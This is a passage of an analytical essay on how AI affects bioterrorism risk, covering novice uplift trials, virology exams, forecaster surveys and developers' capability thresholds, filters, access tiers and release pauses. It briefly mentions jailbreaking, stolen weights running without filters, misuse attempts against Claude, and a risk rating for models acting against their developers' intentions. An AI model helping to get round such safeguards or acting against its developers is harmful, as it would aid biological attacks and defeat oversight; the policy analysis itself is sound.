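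| Assumptions | Attempts per year | Deaths per successful attack | Expected deaths per year without AI | Expected deaths per year with AI | Added by AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.01 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Middle | 0.1 | 100,000 | 100 | 300 | 200 |
| High | 1 | 5,000,000 | 50,000 | 150,000 | 100,000 |

AI triples the risk in every row, but the deaths it adds range from one every five years to 100,000 a year. Repeating the trial with ten times as many people would make the 3% figure more precise but leave nearly all of that disagreement.

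A laboratory trial also can't measure whether the better odds would persuade more people to try, because the researchers recruit and pay the participants. If twice as many people tried, AI would add 500 expected deaths a year in the middle row instead of 200.

### Tests against experts

Most of the evidence concerns the chance of success, and the easiest way to collect it is to give models an exam. The best-known exam, the Virology Capabilities Test of 2025, covers practical problems in virology laboratories and leaves out explicitly hazardous material. Each question requires the test-taker to pick every true statement from a list of four to ten. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts averaged 22.2%, although they had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use anything except language models and colleagues. OpenAI's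 o3, as noted earlier, outscored 94% of the experts.

Models also outscored experts, on average, in later tests. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test focuses on pathogens that biosecurity experts identified as potential weapons. Experts scored 31.0% on it, and the models that Zhang and colleagues tested, all from mid-2025 or earlier, averaged 41.1% without human help. On a molecular biology test, experts scored 32.5% and models 49.2%.

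Scores from different reports are often hard to compare. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) tests the language model Beam on only the 107 of 279 virology questions that don't need an image. Experts score 21.1% on this subset, close to their score on the version Zhang and colleagues used, but a model that reads text well and images badly would score much higher on the subset than on that version.

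Models are also starto do biological work, at least the parts done on a computer, rather than only answer questions about it. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, AI agents have outperformed the median human expert on tasks including DNA design and laboratory automation.

High scores on expert-written questions are weak evidence about what a beginner could do with a model, because the expert has already supplied the relevant details. A beginner with a failed experiment may not know which details matter or recognise a wrong answer.

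### Trials with novices

In December 2024, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* described research on AI and biological risk as nascent and often speculative, and concluded that the models of the time posed no immediate risk. The research has improved a good deal since then, and several teams have now run controlled trials.

Zhang and colleagues, mostly from the company Scale AI and the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, ran their trial entirely on computers. Participants with little or no experience of complex biology experiments worked on eight sets of tasks, for up to 13 hours on the longest. Some had only the internet, while others could also use models including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% without models and 27.7% with them, which was higher than the experts' score. Novices did better with models on seven of the eight sets.

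The exception was a long virology design task, on which novices scored 58.2% without a model and 53.4% with one, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues had given every participant the key scientific paper, and they suspect that this removed most of the model's advantage. If so, models help novices partly by finding the right source.

In Zhang and colleagues' study, novices' accuracy rose from about 5% without models to just over 17% with them, which is roughly three and a half times as high. The study's headline result is that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* repeats the figure. However, 4.16 is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a right answer (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) rather than accuracy. The sample was also small. Ten people without a scientific background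 took all the written tests, including the virology one, and another 47 with scientific and programming experience did the coding tasks.

On most of the tests, the best model working alone beat the novices who used models, apparently because the novices overruled good answers or asked poor questions. This makes the result harder to apply to the future, since people may get better at using models even if the models stop improving.

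A laboratory trial in the same year, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), had a very different result. It recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience. They worked alone, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, on harmless tasks that together resemble the work of building a virus. Half of them, chosen at random, could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety filters switched off. The other half had the internet without any AI.

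Hong and colleagues decided beforehand to judge the trial by how many people finished the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) did so, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

People with AI were ahead of those without it at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. When the task was growing human cells, 68.8% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without it, and they finished about six days sooner on average. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI makes a person about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. So AI might have somewhat reduced people's chance of success, or more than doubled it.

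This trial was too small to show that AI doesn't help novices in the laboratory. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but the tasks turned out to be far harder than expected. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It is better evidence against a very large effect, such as a tenfold increase, at least for the models and people it tested.

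The studies by Zhang et al. and Hong et al. used several of the same models, so their results probably differ more because of the tasks than because of the AI. Participants in the laboratory had to handle cells and equipment, and those with and without AI both rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The models also made frequent mistakes with DNA sequences, which novices would have had difficulty noticing. Participants with AI considered it less helpful in the eighth week than in the second, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

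The laboratory conditions could have biased the result in either direction. Hong and colleagues provided a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. But participants could use the models only during sessions, whereas a determined attacker could study at home and get help from other people. The models are also more than a year old, and developers have since released much more capable ones. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

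### Developers' own studies

The largest recent study by a developer, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), tested how well people could plan attacks with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights asked 527 people with a little scientific training to write attack plans for fictional scenarios, 139 of them in biology. Some used an unnamed model that Amazon had not yet released, some used a search engine, and some wrote a plan without the model and then revised it with the model. Experts scored the plans without knowing which ones AI had helped to write.

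Gupta and colleagues set the criterion for "material uplift" in advance. On at least one measure of quality, the model had to raise the average score by at least a tenth of the scale, and by more than chance would explain, for both new and revised plans. The model met this criterion for radiological weapons but not for the other three kinds. Uplift was smallest for biological weapons.

This is reassuring, but the rule is strict. A model that greatly helped people start a plan but didn't help people revise one would fail it. Gupta and colleagues also checked whether the model's instructions were as good as an expert teacher's. Biology passed this check, with 19% of cases rated at expert level against a bar of 10%, which they chose after discussion with their experts. That bar is reasonable, but someone who chose different bars could have described the same model as more or less worrying.

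Nobody carried out any of the plans. Gupta and colleagues call their experts' estimates of feasibility and casualties "projective rather than empirically grounded". The gap between exam scores and laboratory results suggests that a plan can impress a reader and still fail at the first practical difficulty.

Other studies of planning have produced different results. Gupta and colleagues describe a trial by RAND, an American research organisation, in which some of 15 teams used only the internet and the rest also used a language model. The two groups' plans did not differ significantly in quality, but the models dated from the summer of 2023. Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic found notable uplift in its own trials with Claude 3.7 and Claude 4, in which novices planned how to acquire biological weapons. They say this contributed to the company's decision to apply stricter safeguards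 to Claude Opus 4. They also note that earlier uplift studies had sometimes tested as few as eight to ten people.

### What forecasters expect

None of these experiments measures the chance of an epidemic, so researchers have asked forecasters to estimate it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a 2025 survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting world events. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test.

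The survey also asked about safeguards, using a different scenario. If AI enabled half of all non-experts to make an influenza virus, the median expert put the annual risk at 1.25%. That estimate fell to 0.4% if developers also kept their leading models closed and protected them against jailbreaking (tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions), and if the law required DNA companies to screen their customers and orders. So the experts thought fairly ordinary measures could remove most of the added risk.

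Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. When the Forecasting Research Institute checked with SecureBio, it found that o3 had already done so by April 2025, so the condition for the 1.5% estimate, taken literally, had been met.

Forecasters don't seem to have taken it literally. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues describe a later survey of 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists, whose median estimate for 2028 was again 0.3%. The surveys aren't exactly comparable, because the participants differed and the later one also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage. Still, the test score may have alarmed forecasters more as a hypothetical than it did after a model achieved it.

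Parry and colleagues mainly wanted to see whether people could predict the results of Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial. The median forecast was that 27% of novices with AI would finish the core tasks, about five times the actual figure. Virologists were the least accurate, with a median of 40%, and superforecasters the most accurate, with 16%. Forecasters had underestimated how quickly AI would improve on virology tests but overestimated how much it would help novices in the laboratory.

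Learning the result changed their estimates of the outbreak risk only a little. Of the 65 people who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 did not change it and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Parry and colleagues also asked people what their estimate would be if a repeat of the trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed. The median rose only to 0.7%. Forecasters evidently see laboratory skill as one obstacle among several.

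The forecasters disagreed widely around these medians. In the first round, a quarter of them put the risk at 1 in 20,000 or less, and another quarter put it at 1 in 100 or more. Their definition of a human-caused outbreak also included laboratory accidents, so the forecasts aren't estimates of misuse alone.

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates misuse more directly, but only for attacks by individuals and groups of up to five. Its model first estimates how many serious attempts would get as far as a release, based on how many people have a given level of training, what share of them could make a virus, what share would be caught or otherwise stopped, and what share would try in a given year. It then estimates the harm, based on how likely a release is to become an epidemic and how many people an epidemic would kill.

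Righetti estimates that, without further help from AI, the chance of such an epidemic is 0.15% a year and expected deaths are 2,000 a year. Righetti then supposes that AI raises the share of science graduates who could make an influenza virus by ten percentage points and helps them write satisfactory attack plans. Under these assumptions, the number of people able to make a virus rises from 89,000 to 981,000, the annual chance of an epidemic rises to about 1%, and expected deaths rise to 14,000 a year.

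The number of capable people grows eleven-fold but the risk only seven-fold, because most of the newly capable people belong to groups that Righetti thinks are less likely to attempt an attack than biologists with doctorates. Part of the seven-fold increase arises because Righetti doubles the share of people without such doctorates who would try, on the reasonable but untested view that better prospects of success would attract more attackers.

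Righetti gives a 90% range of 0.15% to 13% for the higher estimate. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the work gave similar median estimates, with the risk rising from 0.1% to 0.6%. They read a draft of Righetti's reasoning before giving their figures, so their estimates are not a fully independent check.

### Why ability is easier to measure than intent or harm

Researchers can run experiments on what people are able to do, but not on how many people want to cause an epidemic. To test ability, they can recruit a few hundred people, divide them at random, give them harmless tasks and repeat the study when a new model appears.

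Righetti compares epidemic terrorism with other rare crimes. Past cases involving chemical, biological and similar weapons suggest about one attempt a year for every 100 million science graduates. Attempts to assassinate American presidents, which Righetti uses as a stand-in, suggest about ten times as many. The reviewers Righetti asked gave estimates for science graduates that ranged from about one attempt per 100 million people to 10,000 per 100 million.

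Better records would help, but only up to a point. The public record contains about eight incidents involving the poison ricin in the United States this century, roughly one every three years, but some specialists told Righetti that the true number was more than ten a year. Police may foil a plot and never publicise it, and someone who gives up early may leave no record. Terrorists also copy one another, so a decade with few incidents may be a poor guide to the next. Governments with secret intelligence can probably do better than academics, though outsiders could not check their figures.

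Righetti counts the severity of epidemics among the better-evidenced parts of the model, because there are centuries of data on natural outbreaks. But the average death toll depends heavily on the very worst epidemics, which are so rare that there is hardly any evidence about them. Most of the methods that Righetti compares give an average of between 1 million and 4.5 million deaths. Excluding epidemics that kill more than 100 million people lowers that range to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million.

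No terrorist has yet caused an epidemic, so it is unclear whether a terrorist attack would behave like a natural outbreak. Walsh adds that the harm depends on "unknowable human behavior". For example, a more severe disease might provoke a faster and stricter public response, and so kill fewer people than a milder one.

Waiting to see whether attacks occur is also a very slow way to correct these estimates. If the true risk of an epidemic attack were 0.15% a year, the chance of seeing none in 20 years would be about 97%. At 1% a year, it would be about 82%. Two decades without an attack would therefore do little to distinguish between Righetti's two scenarios, and by then the models would have changed many times.

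This matters for the choice between framings because the claim that AI-enabled misuse threatens the survival of a state or of humanity concerns the most extreme harm, for which there is the least evidence. Trials of novices can neither confirm nor refute that claim.

### Whether rough numbers help

Some people conclude that putting numbers on AI-enabled biological risk does more harm than good. Others think rough estimates are better than none, because making them forces people to state their assumptions.

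Righetti makes a good case for the second view. Two officials might argue about whether a new AI model is "dangerous" without noticing that they agree about what it can do and disagree about how many people would misuse it. Splitting the risk into parts shows where they disagree. Righetti has put the risk model online so that readers can enter their own figures.

Estimating ability and willingness separately can also produce results that aren't obvious. In Righetti's model, raising only the share of science graduates who could make a virus, to 10%, leaves expected deaths below 10,000 a year. Raising only their willingness to try, to one in a million, leaves expected deaths below 33,000 a year, but doing both pushes the total above 100,000. A government that took this seriously would watch for growing interest in biological attacks as closely as it watched AI models.

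Numbers also make it possible to compare this danger with others. Righetti argues that tens of thousands of expected deaths a year call for action "but not overreaction", since natural pandemics and other health problems need money too. Righetti compares such action to seat belts, a safety measure that let people keep their cars. That argument is harder to make with words such as "catastrophic".

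The objection is that people remember the number and forget how uncertain it was. "AI could raise the annual risk to 1%" fits in a headline more easily than a range of 0.15% to 13%. Righetti also converts the extra deaths into about $100 billion a year, a figure that depends on all six estimates and on the value American officials assign to a life. Each conversion makes the result look more solid without adding evidence. Similarly, the odds ratio of 4.16 from Zhang and colleagues' trial was restated as a claim about accuracy, which then appeared in a review.

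Righetti cites Matthew Bunn's and John Mueller's analyses of nuclear terrorism as an example of experts reaching vastly different conclusions with similar models. If the conclusion depends mostly on each analyst's inputs, the calculation can make a political judgement look like a technical finding.

Rating risks without numbers still requires judgement. Walsh suggests that experts could rate each step of an attack as low, medium or high, and offers a table of such ratings, with a warning that they are one person's view. Two people can agree that a risk is "medium" while one means one in a hundred and the other means one in ten thousand. They would discover this disagreement if they used numbers.

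Managing the risk does not require estimating its total size. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, notes that risk modelling for AI puts less emphasis on quantification. Analysts mostly trace, step by step, how a hazard could lead to harm and look for places to intervene. Chin treats the model's dangerous ability as the hazard, which matches how developers test for it. This approach is close to riskification as Corry defined it, and it relies on the part of the risk that researchers measure best. However, people may start to mistake the ability for the risk itself, much as virologists came to focus on the accidents they could count.

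Rough numbers seem useful for comparisons but much less reliable as measures of the danger's size. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts thought that safeguards would cut the risk by about two-thirds, from 1.25% to 0.4%. Someone who thinks both figures are ten times too high can still find the reduction informative, because the same people answered both questions and much of their general pessimism cancels out. The reduction is still a guess, but it concerns steps officials can take. The 1.25% alone is not enough to justify an emergency power or a decision to do nothing.

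The claim that a risk framing ties policy to evidence is about half right. The framing gives officials a reason to follow trials and tests and to change their minds when the results change. But it doesn't supply evidence about attempts or extreme harm, and a person who wants emergency powers can accept every trial result and still choose the bottom row of the table. Officials who have to write down how many attempts and deaths they are assuming can still make that choice, but other people can then see it and dispute it.

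## Company evaluations, capability thresholds and layered safeguards

AI developers base their rules for biology mostly on what a model can do, because that is the part of the risk they can test. They publish these rules in voluntary documents, usually called frontier safety frameworks, and revise them often. Anthropic's July 2026 version was its ninth in less than three years.

The companies use different terms but follow much the same sequence. A developer decides whom it is worried about, tests whether a new model would help those people, adds safeguards if the model might, decides whether to release it, and then watches how people use it.

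### From threat model to release

A threat model describes who might cause harm and how. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes two for chemical and biological weapons. In the first, people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, try to make a known kind of weapon. In the second, a team with millions of dollars and the help of recent PhDs from leading programmes tries to make a new weapon that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19.

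Each threat model has a capability threshold. An AI model crosses the known-weapons threshold if it could "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain such a weapon and use it. It crosses the novel-weapons threshold if it could "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise that is currently the primary barrier" to new weapons. This means the team could use the model to do work that, with only the best AI models of 2023, would require one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. The 2023 baseline stays fixed as models improve.

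The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also has two levels. A model reaches the High level in biology if it would give a novice meaningful help in making a known threat. It reaches the Critical level if it would enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could carry out the whole process itself using laboratory equipment. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, as revised in September 2025, a model reaches the threshold if it would help people with low to medium resources enough to add to expected harm on a severe scale. All three companies are worried about much the same kind of novice, but each runs and interprets its own tests, so a model could cross one company's threshold and not another's.

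The tests are exams and trials like those described earlier, and Anthropic used to specify them in advance. Since October 2024 its staff have argued from whatever evidence they have, because tests chosen beforehand can miss new dangers or raise false alarms. This makes sense when exams become too easy for new models so quickly, but there is no longer a fixed test result that counts as crossing the threshold, so outsiders can't look one up.

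Developers also choose which dangers to test for. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* gives five criteria for the dangers the company tracks most closely, and one is that the risk should be measurable. Biological misuse meets this criterion only if measuring a model's abilities is enough to measure the risk.

If a model may have crossed a threshold, the company adds safeguards and then decides whether they are good enough. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member in charge of the policy, make the final decision. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report, which must describe the risk that remains after its safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it. If the report relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models pose much the same danger, it must also be approved by the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust,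 a body of outside trustees who help choose the board.

At OpenAI, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards. The company has committed not to release a model at the High capability level until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. For a model at the Critical level, it must minimize them to that standard during development, whether or not it plans a release.

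Work on safeguards continues after a model is released. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) covers misuse in seven areas, including biology, that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards, and shared information with the authorities and other companies where it thought this appropriate. The broadcaster WDBO reports that in one case someone had asked Claude to help make a virus more harmful.

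### Ability and probability

A risk threshold, which limits the likelihood or severity of harm, can lead to a different decision than a capability threshold would. Suppose a company has a rule that its model must not add more than 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a successful biological attack, and its tests suggest that the model raises an attempt's chance of success from 1% to 3%.

If someone makes an attempt once every ten years on average, the model adds 0.1 × 0.02, or about 1 in 500, to the yearly risk, and the company can't release it. If attempts happen once every thousand years, the model adds 1 in 50,000, and the company can release it. The test results are the same in both cases, so the decision depends on a guess about how many people want to attack. With a capability threshold, the company would add safeguards either way.

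A capability threshold doesn't specify when safeguards are good enough, though. The frameworks return to probability for that, but they don't put a number on it. Anthropic recommends that every frontier developer make "a strong argument" that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. OpenAI commits to evaluating how likely severe harms are once its safeguards are in place. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, objects that it is very unclear what level of assurance would be enough. The objection is fair, and it also applies to Anthropic's "strong argument".

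At least some of the ratings in Anthropic's Risk Reports are words, so the claim on its page of policy updates that the reports "quantify risk" (Anthropic, 2026) can suggest more precision than there is. In August 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company raised its estimate of the danger from models that act against their developers' intentions from "very low" to "low". Readers could easily attach different probabilities to either rating.

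The critique of OpenAI's framework also plays down the stakes of biological misuse for models that a company runs on its own computers, on the grounds that small-scale misuse would probably come first, someone would notice, and the company could withdraw the model. This reasoning is more convincing for fraud or hacking than for a pathogen that spreads, because the first successful attack could be large and withdrawing the model afterwards wouldn't contain the outbreak. OpenAI took a similar view in a June 2025 statement quoted in BABL AI's *OpenAI Unveils New Safeguards as AI Nears ‘High’ Capability Threshold in Biology*. The company did not think it acceptable "to wait and see whether a bio threat event occurs" before choosing its safeguards.

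### Layers of protection

In October 2024, before it had a model that needed them, Anthropic described the four layers it planned to put around one:

- **Access controls** match the safeguards to the people using the model. A vetted partner with a beneficial purpose might get fewer restrictions than the general public.
- **Real-time classifiers**, which are separate AI systems, screen requests and answers as a conversation happens.
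- **Later monitoring** examines conversations more thoroughly than there is time for while a user waits.
- **Rapid response** deals with new attempts to get round the other layers.

According to the contents list of its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic had the first three in place for biology by then, along with a bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find and report weaknesses. Security measures protect the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, because anyone who stole them could run the model without the company's filters. For example, Anthropic planned to require more than one person's approval for access to the weights.

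These layers are technically separate but not fully independent, because one company pays for all of them and can tighten or relax them together. DNA synthesis screening is more independent, since the supplier has different owners and customers and can refuse an order regardless of what the AI developer has decided.

### The activation of May 2025

The best-documented use of a biological threshold came in May 2025, when Anthropic was preparing to release Claude Opus 4. At the time, Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), and its earlier models had run under ASL-2. ASL-3, which had stronger filters and better security for the model weights, was for models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

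Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* then in force, the company could release a model with ASL-2 safeguards if the model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. It could also release a model that had crossed a threshold, but only with ASL-3 safeguards and a further assessment confirming that the model didn't need stronger ones.

Tests can also be inconclusive, as they were for Opus 4. Anthropic hadn't established that the model had crossed the threshold but, partly because of its own trials with novices, could no longer rule this out as it had for earlier models. The policy had no separate procedure for doubtful cases. To keep the weaker safeguards, the company had to show that the model was well short of the threshold. It couldn't, so it activated ASL-3 and released the model.

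Anthropic's decision comes closer to Corry's account of riskification than anything in the history of virology. The company adopted a lasting precaution against a condition that might make harm possible, without claiming that an attack was coming, naming an attacker or estimating a probability. It also accepted the burden of proof, whereas the advisory board on virology had started by presuming that research should proceed. The precaution mainly constrained the company and its product. Users lost help with a narrow range of dangerous subjects but didn't have to prove their innocence to keep their accounts.

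OpenAI similarly prepared for its own threshold. According to Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025), its executives told reporters in June 2025 that they expected some successors of o3 to reach the High level in biology, and that the company was adding tests and precautions beforehand. Later, OpenAI applied its framework to a new model's hacking abilities because it "cannot rule out" that they were Critical.

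A change to the safety margin, recorded in the change log of Anthropic's policy, makes the 2025 decision look less strict. The original policy had a numerical buffer, meant to give warning while a model was still well short of the danger level, even if the effective computing power used to train it increased sixfold. Anthropic dropped the number in October 2024 because the science of evaluation was too immature to determine how large the buffer should be. The company was honest about this, and admitted that its tests in one area had never been designed to establish such a buffer. But without a number, the model only has to be "sufficiently far away" from the danger level, and only the company can measure that margin.

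On 14 May 2025, about a week before activating ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protecting model weights against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the biological danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that theft by an employee was unlikely to lead to this. The argument is plausible, but the company changed the standard shortly before it had to meet it, and it didn't need anyone else's permission.

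### Fable and Mythos

Access controls have since become much more prominent. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because the model could find and exploit unknown software flaws, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly*. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) then extended the idea by announcing one underlying model under two names. Fable was for everyone and had strong safeguards, while Mythos was for a small group of organisations and had the safeguards lifted in some areas.

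When someone asked Fable about a restricted subject, a less capable model answered instead. Anthropic had tuned the safeguards to be cautious and expected them to catch some harmless requests, although they activated in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that the models were unavailable for part of June under US export controls and returned at the start of July.

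Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5 describes the model's tests and risks. In it, the company treated the model as having crossed the known-weapons threshold but not the novel-weapons one, and called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if its safeguards were removed.

Doubt therefore affected the verdict differently than it had in 2025. Anthropic couldn't rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the known-weapons threshold, so it treated the model as though it had. It was also unsure whether Mythos 5 had crossed the novel-weapons threshold, but judged that it hadn't. The practical difference was smaller, because the company introduced protective measures for both thresholds anyway, as the AI news site gentic.news points out. The site still thinks that the difficulty of measurement biases the verdict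 towards "not crossed", and proposes intermediate warning levels. These seem sensible, because they would let a company act openly on partial evidence instead of giving a negative verdict and quietly taking precautions in case it is wrong.

In August 2026, Anthropic cut the number of times Fable blocked biological requests by about 85%. According to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026), the company wanted fewer harmless questions to trigger the filters, and it continued to block dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. Anthropic may have found better filters that kept the same margin of safety while hindering biologists less, or it may have accepted slightly more danger because customers were annoyed. The 85% figure doesn't show which, because it measures how often the filters blocked requests, not how much dangerous help they prevented.

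In September, Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 fell short of the novel-weapons threshold. Anthropic published *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) on 9 November. Fable 5.2 is open to all users. Organisations that want Mythos 5.2 for biomedical research or cybersecurity can apply through a verification programme for their field.

The tests behind the November decision show that it depended heavily on judgement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the system card on an exercise with two scenarios, about viruses that infect bacteria and about rare earths. In the first scenario 13 of 16 participants, and in the second 14 of 16, thought they couldn't have finished in the 16 hours allowed without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for an earlier model, Opus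 5.5. Yet no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how original its ideas were.

Mowshowitz, a writer who regularly reviews these documents, agrees that Mythos 5.2 hasn't crossed the novel-weapons threshold, but he objects that nobody outside the company knows what higher score would have crossed it. Each model does somewhat better than the last, and he isn't convinced that the method will give advance warning of the one that crosses the threshold. MCNAIR, which reviewed the same kind of decision for Mythos 5.1, is concerned that people have to run most of the evaluations by hand, and wants independent assessment. A developer could partly answer both objections by publishing, before it tests a model, a range of results that it would regard as crossing the threshold. Gupta and colleagues did this for Amazon's model, so readers could at least see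 where the threshold was.

The two access regimes partly resolve the dual-use problem. With a single public model, a filter strict enough for strangers is too strict for vaccine researchers. Verification lets the company relax the filter for people with a known employer and purpose. This disadvantages researchers who are hard to verify, such as those at small or unfamiliar institutions. Unlike the suspect described earlier, a biologist whose application fails can still use Fable, and nobody reports her to the police. But a private company has decided what tools she may use in her research, and her competitors may have better ones.

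Monitoring has so far produced little evidence about misuse of these models. None of the biological cases in the September threat report involved Fable or Mythos, but Fable had been available for only about two months of the period the report covers.

### The pause of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced two further restrictions in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The company would delay its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, from November until at least January. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the purpose was to let safety and security measures keep up with development.

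The restrictions don't affect models already on sale. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic was moving more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to safety projects. According to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026), Amodei might extend the training delay if progress by January was unsatisfactory. The release pause ends when a condition is met rather than on a set date. It applies only to general release, so Anthropic could still offer restricted access like that of Mythos users.

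None of Anthropic's biological thresholds required this. In the first version of its policy, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. It dropped that general promise when it rewrote the policy in February 2026, arguing that if one careful developer stopped while others went ahead, the least careful companies would set the pace.

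Anthropic now commits to delay only in narrow circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead over its rivals, and only for models that could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. Crossing a biological threshold doesn't trigger the commitment. OpenAI's 2025 framework also allows for competition, since the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, as AINews' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* notes.

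Anthropic kept the freedom to pause whenever it sees fit, and used it in November. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that no particular incident prompted the delay, which Amodei presented as part of holding the company to a higher standard. So the company was more cautious than its written policy required, and it can drop the extra caution just as freely. Investors don't seem to have minded, since the shares rose on the news, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). A costlier pause would be better evidence of how firmly the company holds to its precautions.

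### Riskified, threat-like or ordinary

Discourse is the least clear of the three indicators introduced earlier. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" for dangers such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". Amodei calls the present "this most treacherous stretch of the journey" and writes that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build AI first. A reader of these passages alone would expect emergency politics to follow.

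But in the same essay Amodei rejects the idea that AI is a roll of the dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He argues that the risk depends on how people build and govern the technology, and that they can make it very small but "never reduce risks to precisely zero". This is risk language in Corry's sense, and it admits that some danger will remain, which earlier proved important for keeping emergency measures out. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* has a similar mixture. It describes a growing array of biological threats and proposes strengthening resilience and preparedness faster than AI adds to the risk.

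Company rules about stopping fit securitization poorly, even though they look like the most threat-like part of company practice. A developer that holds back its own model breaks no rule that would otherwise bind it. It has no emergency powers to use and needs no audience to grant them. Developers can at most ask a government to securitize the issue, and Amodei's requests in November were for laws on testing, auditing and the pace of development.

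Secrecy is a better argument for the threat reading, although withholding the details of a dangerous experiment is compatible with any of the three readings. Anthropic may remove material from the public version of a Risk Report for reasons that include public safety and national security restrictions. Since July 2026 it has had to show the complete version to at least 200 employees; before then, all staff with regular clearance could see it. But it also removes trade secrets and personal information, as any company might, and it has to disclose that each redaction exists. Withholding details becomes a problem when outsiders can no longer tell whether the report's conclusion follows from the evidence.

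The case for calling all this ordinary product safety is stronger. Anthropic's stated aim is that "the benefits of our models exceed their costs", which describes a trade-off rather than a safety margin. Each Risk Report has to explain why the benefits justify the remaining risk. Much of the work, such as tuning filters, paying people to find flaws and vetting customers, resembles what banks and software companies routinely do. The February 2026 rewrite also moved the policy in this direction by dropping Anthropic's promise to reduce its own models' risk to an acceptable level whatever its rivals did. A safety margin that depends on competitors' actions is open to bargaining from the start.

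These tools are hard to explain as product safety alone. Ordinary product testing looks for faults that are likely to occur, whereas these companies maintain permanent systems against a kind of attack that nobody has yet carried out with AI. The companies adopted these systems before anyone had shown that the models were dangerous enough to need them. For known weapons, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections regardless of what competitors do. This precaution has no end date and has already outlasted several generations of models.

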